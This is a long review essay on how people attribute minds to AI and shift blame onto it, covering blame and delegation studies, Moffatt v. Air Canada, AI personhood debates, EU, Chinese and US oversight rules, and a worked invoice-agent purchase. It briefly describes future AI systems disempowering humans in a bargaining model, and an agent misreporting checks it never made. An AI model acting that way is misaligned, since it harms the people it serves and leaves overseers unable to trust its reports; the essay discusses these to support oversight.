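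The fall in the company's share is also statistically fragile. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports one-sided tests for the third study, with p = 0.04 for the system and 0.045 for the company. Two-sided tests would give about 0.09 for each, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is particularly hard to justify for the company, because Joo had not predicted which party would receive less blame. The evidence is fair that people blame an AI system more when it seems to have a mind, but weak that they blame the humans involved less. The same caution applies to the finding that managers assigned ALEX-3 more responsibility and themselves less, because they were also dividing 100 points.

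Which measure is more realistic depends on the setting. A court can order several parties to pay, and can fine a developer without reducing the hospital's fine, but an internal inquiry may stop once it finds one culprit. Even then, Joo's participants gave the company more than twice as much blame as they gave Tony.

### Handing over a moral choice

People may also use an AI system to avoid responsibility before anything has gone wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) reports two experiments, carried out with Nora Szech, in which more than 5,600 people were given a choice between two charitable donations. The default was $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, and the alternative was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could choose for themselves or, depending on their group, hand the choice to an AI system or to another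 participant. In the version with real stakes, the researchers made the donation for one participant in ten.

In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17 per cent handed the moral decision to the AI system and 6.75 per cent to another person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8 per cent chose the AI system and 18.3 per cent another person. The AI system had no name, voice or personality, so some people will delegate a moral decision to a machine even without these humanlike features.

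Participants who delegated the choice felt less responsible for it. On a five-point scale, responsibility ratings were 4.13 among people who kept the choice and 3.13 among those who gave it to the AI system. When the delegate was a human, the ratings were 3.97 and 3.21. The difference was somewhat larger with AI. People who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate, so delegating did not necessarily cause these differences.

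The reasons people gave in the first experiment suggest that they didn't delegate only to avoid responsibility. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI system, 30 wrote that it would make a better decision and 13 that they wanted to pass on responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, only one expected a better decision and 12 wanted to pass on responsibility. Yet participants knew nothing about how the AI system decided. It was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves.

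Hüholt suspects that people persuade themselves the system is capable because this makes delegating look sensible. When AI was the available delegate, people rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When the delegate was a person, the rating for AI was 2.47 in both cases. Ratings of the AI system's capacity for experience rose slightly when the donation was real, from 1.70 to 1.83, but ratings of its intelligence did not change reliably.

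These differences are small, and real stakes could have changed people's opinions for other reasons. But they raise the possibility that delegating to an AI system sometimes leads people to see a mind in it, as well as the other way round. For example, a manager who wants to hand off a decision about redundancies has a motive to believe that ALEX-3 understands what redundancy means for people.

### Air Canada's chatbot

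The best-known legal test of whether a chatbot can be blamed is a small claim in British Columbia over discounted air fares. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel.

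Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back for about C$1,640 and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. The airline did not pay the refund, and Moffatt brought a claim.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

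Air Canada's argument would have covered human staff too, but Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took it to mean in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a fixed page or a conversation.

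Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

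Rivers did not need to decide whether the chatbot could think, because Air Canada would probably have lost even if a human employee had given the same advice. Businesses are usually responsible for what their staff tell customers. The ruling also shows that the duty to check a system's output depends on who is relying on it. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had to verify ChatGPT's output, but an airline passenger did not have to verify information from the airline's own chatbot.

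The case has limited authority. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. As National Magazine noted, small claims courts probably won't set the rules on companies' liability for AI.

### Later cases

*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports a later, similar ruling against a much larger company. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI summaries that connected two publishers to scams, although none of the sources cited in the summaries made the connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as "the defendant's own statements".

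Heaton also describes an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, who is often responsible for what the agent does. On this view, calling an AI system an agent increases its operator's responsibility.

American courts have let claims against AI companies proceed without finally deciding them. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation case brought by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes an earlier case, in which a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbot for months. The company argued that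 users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law did not apply because it provided a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on either ground.

None of these defences requires the AI system to have a mind. Companies seem to use an AI system's apparent mind more in public relations than in court. When the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in 2025, its developer, xAI, attributed the posts to a code update that was independent of the underlying model. Stanger and Schneier point out that the apology for the posts appeared under Grok's name. This makes the chatbot look like the offender, although only the company could have tested the update.

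### The dispute over legal personhood

A legal person can hold rights and duties, and need not be human. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) distinguish *natural* personhood, which people have because of what they are, from *juristic* personhood, which the law gives to companies for practical reasons. They oppose granting either to current AI systems. In their view, natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good and bad. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness these networks did have would not meet these requirements.

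Hoel and Aguirre oppose juristic personhood for AI because of concerns about power and liability. A company run entirely by AI could inherit rights that companies have won over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that AI systems are easier to anthropomorphise than companies and can argue for more rights themselves. Hoel and Aguirre want AI systems to be controlled by natural persons, listed in a register, and made to produce decisions that a court can read, so that nobody can use AI to avoid liability.

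In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) give the best reply to the worry that AI rights would prevent human control. They argue that American law could recognise some future AI systems as natural persons and still require an off-switch. Courts already balance rights against each other and require fair procedures before the state restricts them. Under public health law, for instance, the state can confine someone with a dangerous infection while still recognising them as a person. Alexander and Simon would permit a reversible suspension that preserves the system's state, and find permanent deletion harder to justify. Their argument shows that rights need not forbid a shutdown, but a legal power to suspend a system is useful only if people can still do so in practice.

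In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue that society should choose not to treat AI as conscious, in order to protect human rights. They say that no test can establish consciousness without contestable human judgement, and that arguments about AI consciousness are really about legal protection for AI. They warn that recognising AI as conscious would let powerful people create such systems at will and shift blame for wrongdoing onto them, and that protecting AI speech could drown out human speech. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, similarly warn that robot rights could protect companies from accountability.

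However, the choice Naaman and Pasquale recommend could be a serious moral mistake, because if no test can show that a system is conscious, no test can show that it isn't. That choice would also do little to stop people deflecting blame, since Stanford's leaders blamed an algorithm that nobody thought was conscious. A rule that makes the operator pay for the harm addresses that problem more directly, whatever people believe about consciousness.

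*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that giving AI systems some legal rights would make people safer. The argument concerns future systems that can pursue long-term plans and have goals people don't share. Under current law, such systems can't own property or enforce a contract, so neither they nor people can rely on peaceful bargains with the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it disempowers the other and gets 5, while its victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

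Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. If these rights made peaceful trade worth 4 more to each side, lasting peace would be worth 7, and neither side would do better by attacking a peaceful partner. A side that expected to be attacked would still do better by attacking (1 rather than 0), so trade could sustain peace but not guarantee it. The sceptics' strongest objection is that property and contracts would also give a system with hostile goals more means to pursue them. The argument also depends on people continuing to have something to offer that the system could not more easily take or make for itself.

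An AI system that owned property could pay damages, but this might leave victims worse off. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca on what happens if AI entities receive *limited liability*, meaning that owners don't have to pay the entities' debts. Because such entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can divide its business among many of them, each with little money.

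Suppose a firm runs 100 agents as separate legal entities with $10,000 each. If one causes $1 million of harm, its victims can recover only 1 per cent. The agents may share a model, so a single defect could make all 100 fail together, causing $100 million of harm with only $1 million to pay for it. Zucca argues that the model developer's incentives then matter most, yet the developer bears only a small fraction of such harm under current rules. Limited liability would therefore need to come with a rule that makes the developer or owner pay.

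Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can divide up to solve particular problems. For example, a state could require an AI agent to be registered and insured so that victims can claim against it, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. This partly avoids the slippery slope, but Zucca's problem returns if the insurance is too small.

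### What American states have done

At least four American states had explicitly prohibited AI personhood by November 2026, according to Hoel and Aguirre. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These three short laws also deny personhood to things such as animals or bodies of water. They don't set out who must pay when an AI system causes harm, so the ordinary rules on negligence, contracts and defective products still apply.

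Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from serving as company directors or officers, and make the owner or user responsible for harm they cause. Developers could also be liable for defects. Declaring AI systems non-sentient adds little to the liability rule, which would work equally well if the legislature left the question of sentience open.

Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a form of company run entirely by an AI agent. American companies often register in one state and do business in others, so another state's ban on AI personhood might not keep such a company out. As a company, it would be a legal person even if the law still treated the agent running it as software.

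### Two separate mistakes

An institution could treat an AI system as accountable even though the system has no interests and nothing to lose. A fine wouldn't deter it, and an apology from it would require no sacrifice from anyone. Companies don't have feelings either, but they have assets that their owners and directors care about losing. Holding an AI system with neither interests nor assets responsible would leave the victim with nobody to recover damages from and give the people behind the system less reason to be careful.

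The opposite mistake is to dismiss the interests of a system that has them. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, argues that AI development may soon produce systems that might be moral persons or might fall far short. In *Talk for Notre Dame, November 19* (2019), he had said that giving full rights to systems that don't deserve them would sometimes mean sacrificing human lives for "empty shells", and that denying rights to systems that do deserve them would be the moral equivalent of slavery and murder. *AI rights will divide us* adds that there could be billions or trillions of such systems, so the suffering could be enormous.

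An institution can guard against both mistakes because it can protect something without holding it responsible. The law forbids cruelty to dogs but makes the owner pay when a dog bites. Naaman and Pasquale note that Anthropic has banned abusive behaviour towards its models. Such a rule does not make a model answerable for anything. A hospital could avoid needless cruelty to an AI system, in case it can suffer, and still accept full responsibility for the system's errors.

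An AI system's reliability doesn't determine whether it has interests or who should answer for its errors. A pocket calculator almost never makes a mistake but has no interests, and a newborn baby can suffer even though it can't do any useful work. The error rate does help to show whether people took reasonable care. If Air Canada had tested its chatbot on a thousand fare questions and found one wrong answer, it would have had a better defence against negligence, but the chatbot would still have been part of its website.

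## Rules and practices that tie reliance to evidence

A firm that thinks its staff rely too much on ALEX-3 can intervene at four steps. It can remove *signs* of a mind, such as the system's name, or try to change what staff *attribute* to the system, for instance by explaining how it works. It can also limit *reliance* directly, by not letting the system release payments, or improve the *review* of its output. Limiting reliance and improving review can work whatever the cause of the overreliance. Changing the signs or the attribution helps only if they are the cause, and professionals often over-rely on AI for other reasons.

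### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current rule on human oversight, which requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output automatically or too readily. Most of the article concerns review, but this clause is meant to change how overseers rely on the system.

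Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have separate duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor each system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell employees before using it on them at work. If they have reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

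Lawmakers postponed both articles in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until someone substantially modifies them, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The law firm COBALT attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidance. It adds that lawmakers softened a duty to train staff. Companies once had to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but now need only take measures to support it.

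*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a human can really take over from a high-risk system. A tool that drafts budgets, like ALEX-3, probably won't count as high-risk even then, so its users will still depend on contracts and their employer's rules.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list avoiding overreliance and helping people to calibrate their trust among its aims. The notice corrects the belief that a human is replying, but it gives no information about reliability and is the same whether the system is right 99 per cent or 60 per cent of the time.

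The non-binding guidelines also exempt systems that are obviously artificial to their users, such as assistants for properly trained employees and diagnostic tools for trained health professionals. These users probably lose little without a notice. The radiologists who followed wrong ratings already believed that an AI product had suggested them, and the managers who checked ALEX-3's budgets knew that it was an AI system.

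Under another part of the guidelines, which may be more useful at work, AI agents should disclose the person they act for, and calling a system an "assistant" is not enough to show that it is artificial. A supplier who got an email from Heath Ledger, the imagined accounts-payable agent, would then know that it was software and who was responsible for keeping its promises.

### Rules in China and the United States

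China regulates the signs of a mind more directly. Its rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate a person's personality and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. Providers must tell users that they are not talking to a real person. Fines can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

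The rules exclude work assistants and customer service that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction, and Latham & Watkins think systems for a firm's internal use probably fall outside them too. The boundary is not entirely clear, since Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists customer service among the areas where human-like services operate. A service bot that remembered a customer's divorce and asked about it every week might come under the rules, but ALEX-3 would not. No published study seems to have tested yet whether the rules change how much users rely on the services they cover.

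Many American states have passed laws on disclosure and user safety for companion chatbots, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Rules on professional use depend on the field. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that how thoroughly lawyers must verify AI output depends on the tool and the task. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. All three concern review, whether or not a system seems to have a mind.

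### The case against oversight duties

Most of these rules assume that a person can catch a system's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world and concludes that the evidence does not support this assumption. Some policies restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, which an agency can get around by having someone click "approve". Others leave the final decision to a person, or require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

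Green cites evidence that people both follow bad advice and reject good advice. London police who oversaw a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrule risk-assessment software, but frequently to detain people it recommended releasing.

Green also argues that oversight duties make flawed systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, software that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but still let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. That discretion doesn't solve the problem if judges can't reliably tell when the software is wrong. Such oversight may also leave front-line staff to take the blame for a system they didn't choose and can't change.

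In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims that companies use to look greener than they are. They advise asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A combination can fail this test and still improve on the person, for example if a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time, an AI system 85 per cent and the two together 80 per cent. The review also found that combining the two brought gains in cases where people were better than the AI.

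*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises Article 14 for placing the explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias on providers, when deployers control many of the causes, such as workload, training and whether reviewers are held accountable for their decisions. A provider might treat a warning in the manual as enough. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers have a similar duty under Article 26, though its text doesn't mention automation bias.

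The duty would also be hard to enforce. A single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, and people may disagree about which decisions were bad. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers selection fair if women's success rate is at least 80 per cent of men's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent and the system fails the test, but it would have passed if it had picked one more woman. An overseer who accepts the list may be deferring to the system or may reasonably think the difference is due to chance.

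They add that warnings could make people reject too much good advice. The Act mentions automation bias but not *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider worried about fines therefore has a reason to encourage overseers to overrule the system too often, even though that also harms people.

In reply to these criticisms, Laux and Ruschemeier themselves point out that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a warning that changes nothing shouldn't be enough for a provider to comply. They want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from checklists to experiments. An auditor can quickly confirm that a system has a stop button, but only a test with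 users can show whether they press it when they should. Such tests cost more and require expertise in research methods.

Another reply is that organisations shouldn't ask one reviewer to do everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes. A bank might approve a lending system as a whole, monitor its results weekly, and have a person decide each loan that exceeds a certain amount or goes to a vulnerable customer. The same work describes two conditions for meaningful control. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it.

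European data protection law may also close part of the loophole. Laux and Ruschemeier cite an EU Court of Justice ruling on credit scores from the company SCHUFA. If a lender's decision depends decisively on the score, the scoring can count as an automated decision even if a person at the lender formally has the final say.

Green doesn't want to abolish human review either. He proposes *institutional oversight*, which would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human review works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. In the Robodebt case, this might have made the lawyers' 2014 warning public before the scheme sent out any debts. But the process would be slow, and a public body can carelessly approve a weak justification.

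Green's argument is strong against rules that require only a person's presence, but it doesn't show that people can never oversee AI well. The dermatologists who used CORA corrected far more answers than they made worse, and Green notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Because the value of review varies so much, it makes more sense to require organisations to measure it than to assume that review works.

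### Changing how a system seems

Some proposals would have AI systems show fewer signs of a mind. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in a 2025 essay that companies should build AI "for people; not to be a person". He wanted systems to present themselves only as AI, avoid claiming feelings or a wish to live, and sometimes remind users of the systems' limits. His main concern was that people would believe AI systems were conscious and campaign for their rights.

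In 2025, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed a different principle, the *emotional alignment design policy*, under which designers should make a system provoke emotional reactions that suit its real capacities and moral status. Unsuitable reactions may be too strong, too weak or of the wrong kind. For a system that clearly has no feelings, the two proposals lead to much the same design. They differ for a system that might have feelings, because making it seem like a mere tool would then mislead people about something that matters morally. Schwitzgebel and Sebo acknowledge that experts disagree about which systems have moral status, so designers may not know how a system should appear.

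Neither proposal would necessarily reduce overreliance much. A system that never claims to feel anything can still seem highly intelligent, and people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT tended to follow its advice more. Humanlike features also made no difference to how many points people entrusted to a chatbot. Institutions would benefit more from extending Schwitzgebel and Sebo's principle from feelings to competence. Under the extended principle, a system that is right 60 per cent of the time on some type of question should not sound certain when it answers one.

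Developers can probably stop a language model from claiming to be conscious without making it worse at understanding people. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested this by partly undoing the effects of safety training in language models. They found that a model's tendency to attribute a mind to itself and other technology was separate, in both its answers and its internal workings, from its *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe or want.

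However, Kim and colleagues found that, as a side effect, models with safety training attributed less of a mind to animals than people do. This matters little in a budgeting tool, but could matter if a farm inspector asked whether animals were suffering. The models were small, so larger ones may respond differently.

A later study, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), likewise found social reasoning largely intact. It shows how easily developers can change what a model reports about itself. The model's average rating of its own mind was 2.17 after ordinary training, 4.77 after the researchers removed the safety mechanisms, and 7.04 when they strengthened an internal pattern associated with agreeing that it is conscious. If a technical adjustment can more than triple these ratings, buyers can learn little about a product from its vendor's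 decision to let it talk about its feelings.

Organisations can also change how people talk about AI. The Associated Press's 2026 style rules discourage journalists from describing AI systems as if they had human characteristics. One objection is that plain mental verbs can be useful. "ALEX-3 thinks these two invoices are duplicates" quickly conveys that ALEX-3 will probably hold one back and could be wrong. Readers aren't misled if they take "thinks" as shorthand, as in Shevlin's roleplay view. A stiff alternative such as "a duplication determination was generated" may be harder to understand and no more accurate.

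A ban on mental verbs would probably have little effect on reliance, since humanlike metaphors in news stories and product descriptions had no clear effect in experiments. Naming the people who made a decision may matter more. Writing that an AI agent, ALEX-3, "paid the wrong supplier" leaves out the person who set the payment limit and the person who approved the invoice. A firm can also easily take AI agents off its organisation chart, although the evidence that listing them there weakens review comes from only a small group of managers.

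### Trials of training, explanations and deciding first

Training doesn't seem to be enough to change what people attribute to a system. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, wrong advice misled doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests this happens because a false statement can be so plausible that even doctors who know about such errors don't notice it. A warning about a particular case helps more, as the traffic-light signals did in Qazi and colleagues' second trial.

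Explanations are meant to improve review, but their record is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. For example, an AI system that reports a contract's notice period can cite the page and clause, which a lawyer can check in seconds. But if a system forecasts next year's sales and gives three paragraphs of reasons, a manager would almost have to redo the forecast to check them. The American exemption for software that lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations therefore makes most sense where that review is quick.

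*Cognitive forcing* aims to curb over-reliance by interrupting people before they accept a system's answer. The most common version makes them record their own decision before they see the system's. According to *AI Watchdog*, this reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in tasks with a single decision. But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard about problems. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the measures that worked best in earlier research were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. An office under pressure may soon abandon such measures, or staff may type in any answer to get to the next screen.

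Even where deciding first doesn't reduce overreliance, it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice. An organisation can then count how often the advice corrected its staff and how often it led them to abandon a right answer, as Chanda and colleagues did with dermatologists. It could require reviewers to decide first in one case in twenty, which would produce the data without slowing all the work.

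### Measuring the reviewers

An organisation can test how well its staff review AI output by planting errors and counting how many they find. Airports have long done something similar, with software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. *EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29 per cent of ratings that were wrong by two points and 55 per cent of those wrong by four.

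Errors are rarer in ordinary work. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers with these rates would catch 22 of the errors and raise 95 false alarms, so only about one objection in five would be justified. Colleagues might start to ignore the objections, including the justified ones.

The experts also often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised their own ratings 21 per cent of the time when the AI's rating contained a planted error, compared with 17 per cent when it was correct. An employer should therefore measure whether errors remain in the final document, not just whether reviewers express doubt.

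A small test gives only a rough result. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. To find out whether ALEX-3's name makes its reviewers less careful, a firm could show half of them the same drafts labelled as the work of an unnamed tool. But it would need almost 400 planted errors under each label for a good chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent. The planted errors should also resemble real ones, and someone must remove them before the documents go out.

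Hospitals can run such tests without affecting real patients' care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which 20 radiology residents judged invented cases. It recommends this kind of simulation for studying how clinicians use AI before they use it at work. Written cases leave out much of what a doctor would see, so good results on them don't guarantee the same on a ward.

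Employers can test AI reviewers in the same way. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted one wrong figure in each AI-written financial summary and had another AI model check the summaries. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one figure in the companies' accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. In this simple task, it missed errors mainly because it was allowed too few lookups, not because it failed to recognise them once it looked. Although the experiment isn't evidence about people, it suggests that a firm should specify which figures an AI reviewer must look up, since "reviewed by a second AI" could mean that it checked one figure or all of them.

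*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which concludes that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, counts it as a success when a researcher refuses to approve a flawed study. This is reasonable because the purpose of review is to stop bad work. An organisation that counts the errors its reviewers let through also needs to count the good work they reject, since a reviewer who refused everything would let no errors through.

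### Responsibility, second reviews and logs

Holding people accountable for the result can improve their review. In a simulated flight task published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the idea that managers check ALEX-3's work less carefully because they feel less responsible for it. But the person held accountable also needs some power, or they become the kind of scapegoat Green describes. Whoever answers for ALEX-3's budgets should be able to lower its approval limit, give reviewers more time or switch it off.

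Managers at firms with AI agents on the organisation chart also passed more of ALEX-3's work to another reviewer. If requests for a second review rose from 50 to 72 per cent of 1,000 drafts, and each review took 15 minutes, second reviews would take 55 more hours. A strict limit on requests would save that time but might stop reviewers from raising justified doubts. A better rule would have the first reviewer write down what they checked and what still worries them, and stay responsible for the draft. With a note such as "Row 14 doesn't match the payroll file", rather than "please take another look", the next reviewer would know where to start. No trial seems to have tested such a rule.

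After something goes wrong, investigators should start with logs rather than the system's own account, because models' explanations often leave out what influenced them. If an agent paid a fraudster and then reported that it had checked the bank details against the contract, a log of the files it opened would show whether the contract was among them. Logs can also reveal weak review. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look at the times of decisions for signs of inattention, such as 40 long budgets approved by one reviewer in ten minutes.

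A log is useful only if it survives and the right people can read it. The six-month minimum under Article 26 would be too short for a dispute like the one over Horizon, which lasted many years. The subpostmasters in that dispute had difficulty getting fault records. A buyer can avoid this by having the vendor agree in the contract to hand over complete logs, including the model version that produced each output.

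### One purchase, from demonstration to approval threshold

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay invoices. Before anyone there sees a product, the finance director writes down what an error and a check would each cost, so that a good demonstration can't change those figures later. The vendor then presents Nora, an agent with a pleasant voice that explains how carefully it looks for duplicate invoices. The buyers think Nora is clever, but they give no marks for this. They test each of the vendor's claims, for example by including duplicate invoices to see whether Nora detects them.

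The company next runs Nora on 600 past invoices for which it knows the right decision, 400 from established suppliers and 200 from a unit that it has just bought. The company should also run a separate test with false information in the instructions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes research by Omar and colleagues in which six language models read 300 patient descriptions that each contained one false detail. The models elaborated on the false detail in 66 per cent of answers on average, and in 44 per cent when the researchers added a prompt meant to prevent this. Newer models may do better, but a buyer can easily check by telling Nora that the company has already agreed to a price increase when it hasn't.

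Nora makes two mistakes with the 400 invoices from established suppliers and eight with the 200 from the new unit. The company now has to decide which payments a person should approve. If a wrong payment loses the whole amount, a check is worth its cost when the invoice is larger than:

approval threshold = cost of a check ÷ (share of errors that reviewers catch × Nora's error rate)

A check costs $3 of a clerk's time, and clerks caught 60 per cent of the mistakes planted in a test. For established suppliers, the threshold is $3 ÷ (0.6 × 0.005), or $1,000. The 0.005 is the error rate from two mistakes in 400, and so low a count could be luck. The company can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1.6 per cent, so it starts with a lower threshold based on that figure.

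| Source of invoice | Mistakes in the test | Threshold at the observed error rate | Error rate could be as high as | Starting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established suppliers | 2 of 400 | $1,000 | 1.6% | about $310 |
| New unit | 8 of 200 | $125 | 7% | about $70 |

A single threshold for all invoices would be too strict for one group or too lax for the other. The formula also has the odd effect of justifying fewer checks when clerks catch fewer mistakes. If they caught only 30 per cent of mistakes, each threshold would double, because a check would be worth half as much. Before accepting fewer checks, the company should improve them, for example by having clerks compare each invoice with the purchase order.

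Nora pays invoices below the threshold without approval, so the company checks a random sample of 100 of them each month. For established suppliers, the company suspends automatic payments if it finds three or more mistakes in the sample. If Nora's error rate stays at 0.5 per cent, this rule will cause a false alarm in about one month in 70. If the rate rises to 4 per cent, the rule will suspend payments in about three months out of four. When the results stay good for long enough, the director can raise the threshold.

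Buyers often assume that someone else will do all this. An adviser writing for IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that many organisations preparing for Article 26 think of their own duties as "the vendor's job". The vendor can test Nora in general, but it doesn't have the new unit's invoices and can't measure how carefully the company's clerks check them. It does know when it is about to replace the model that Nora runs on, so the contract should require it to notify the company in time to repeat the test before the new model makes any payments.
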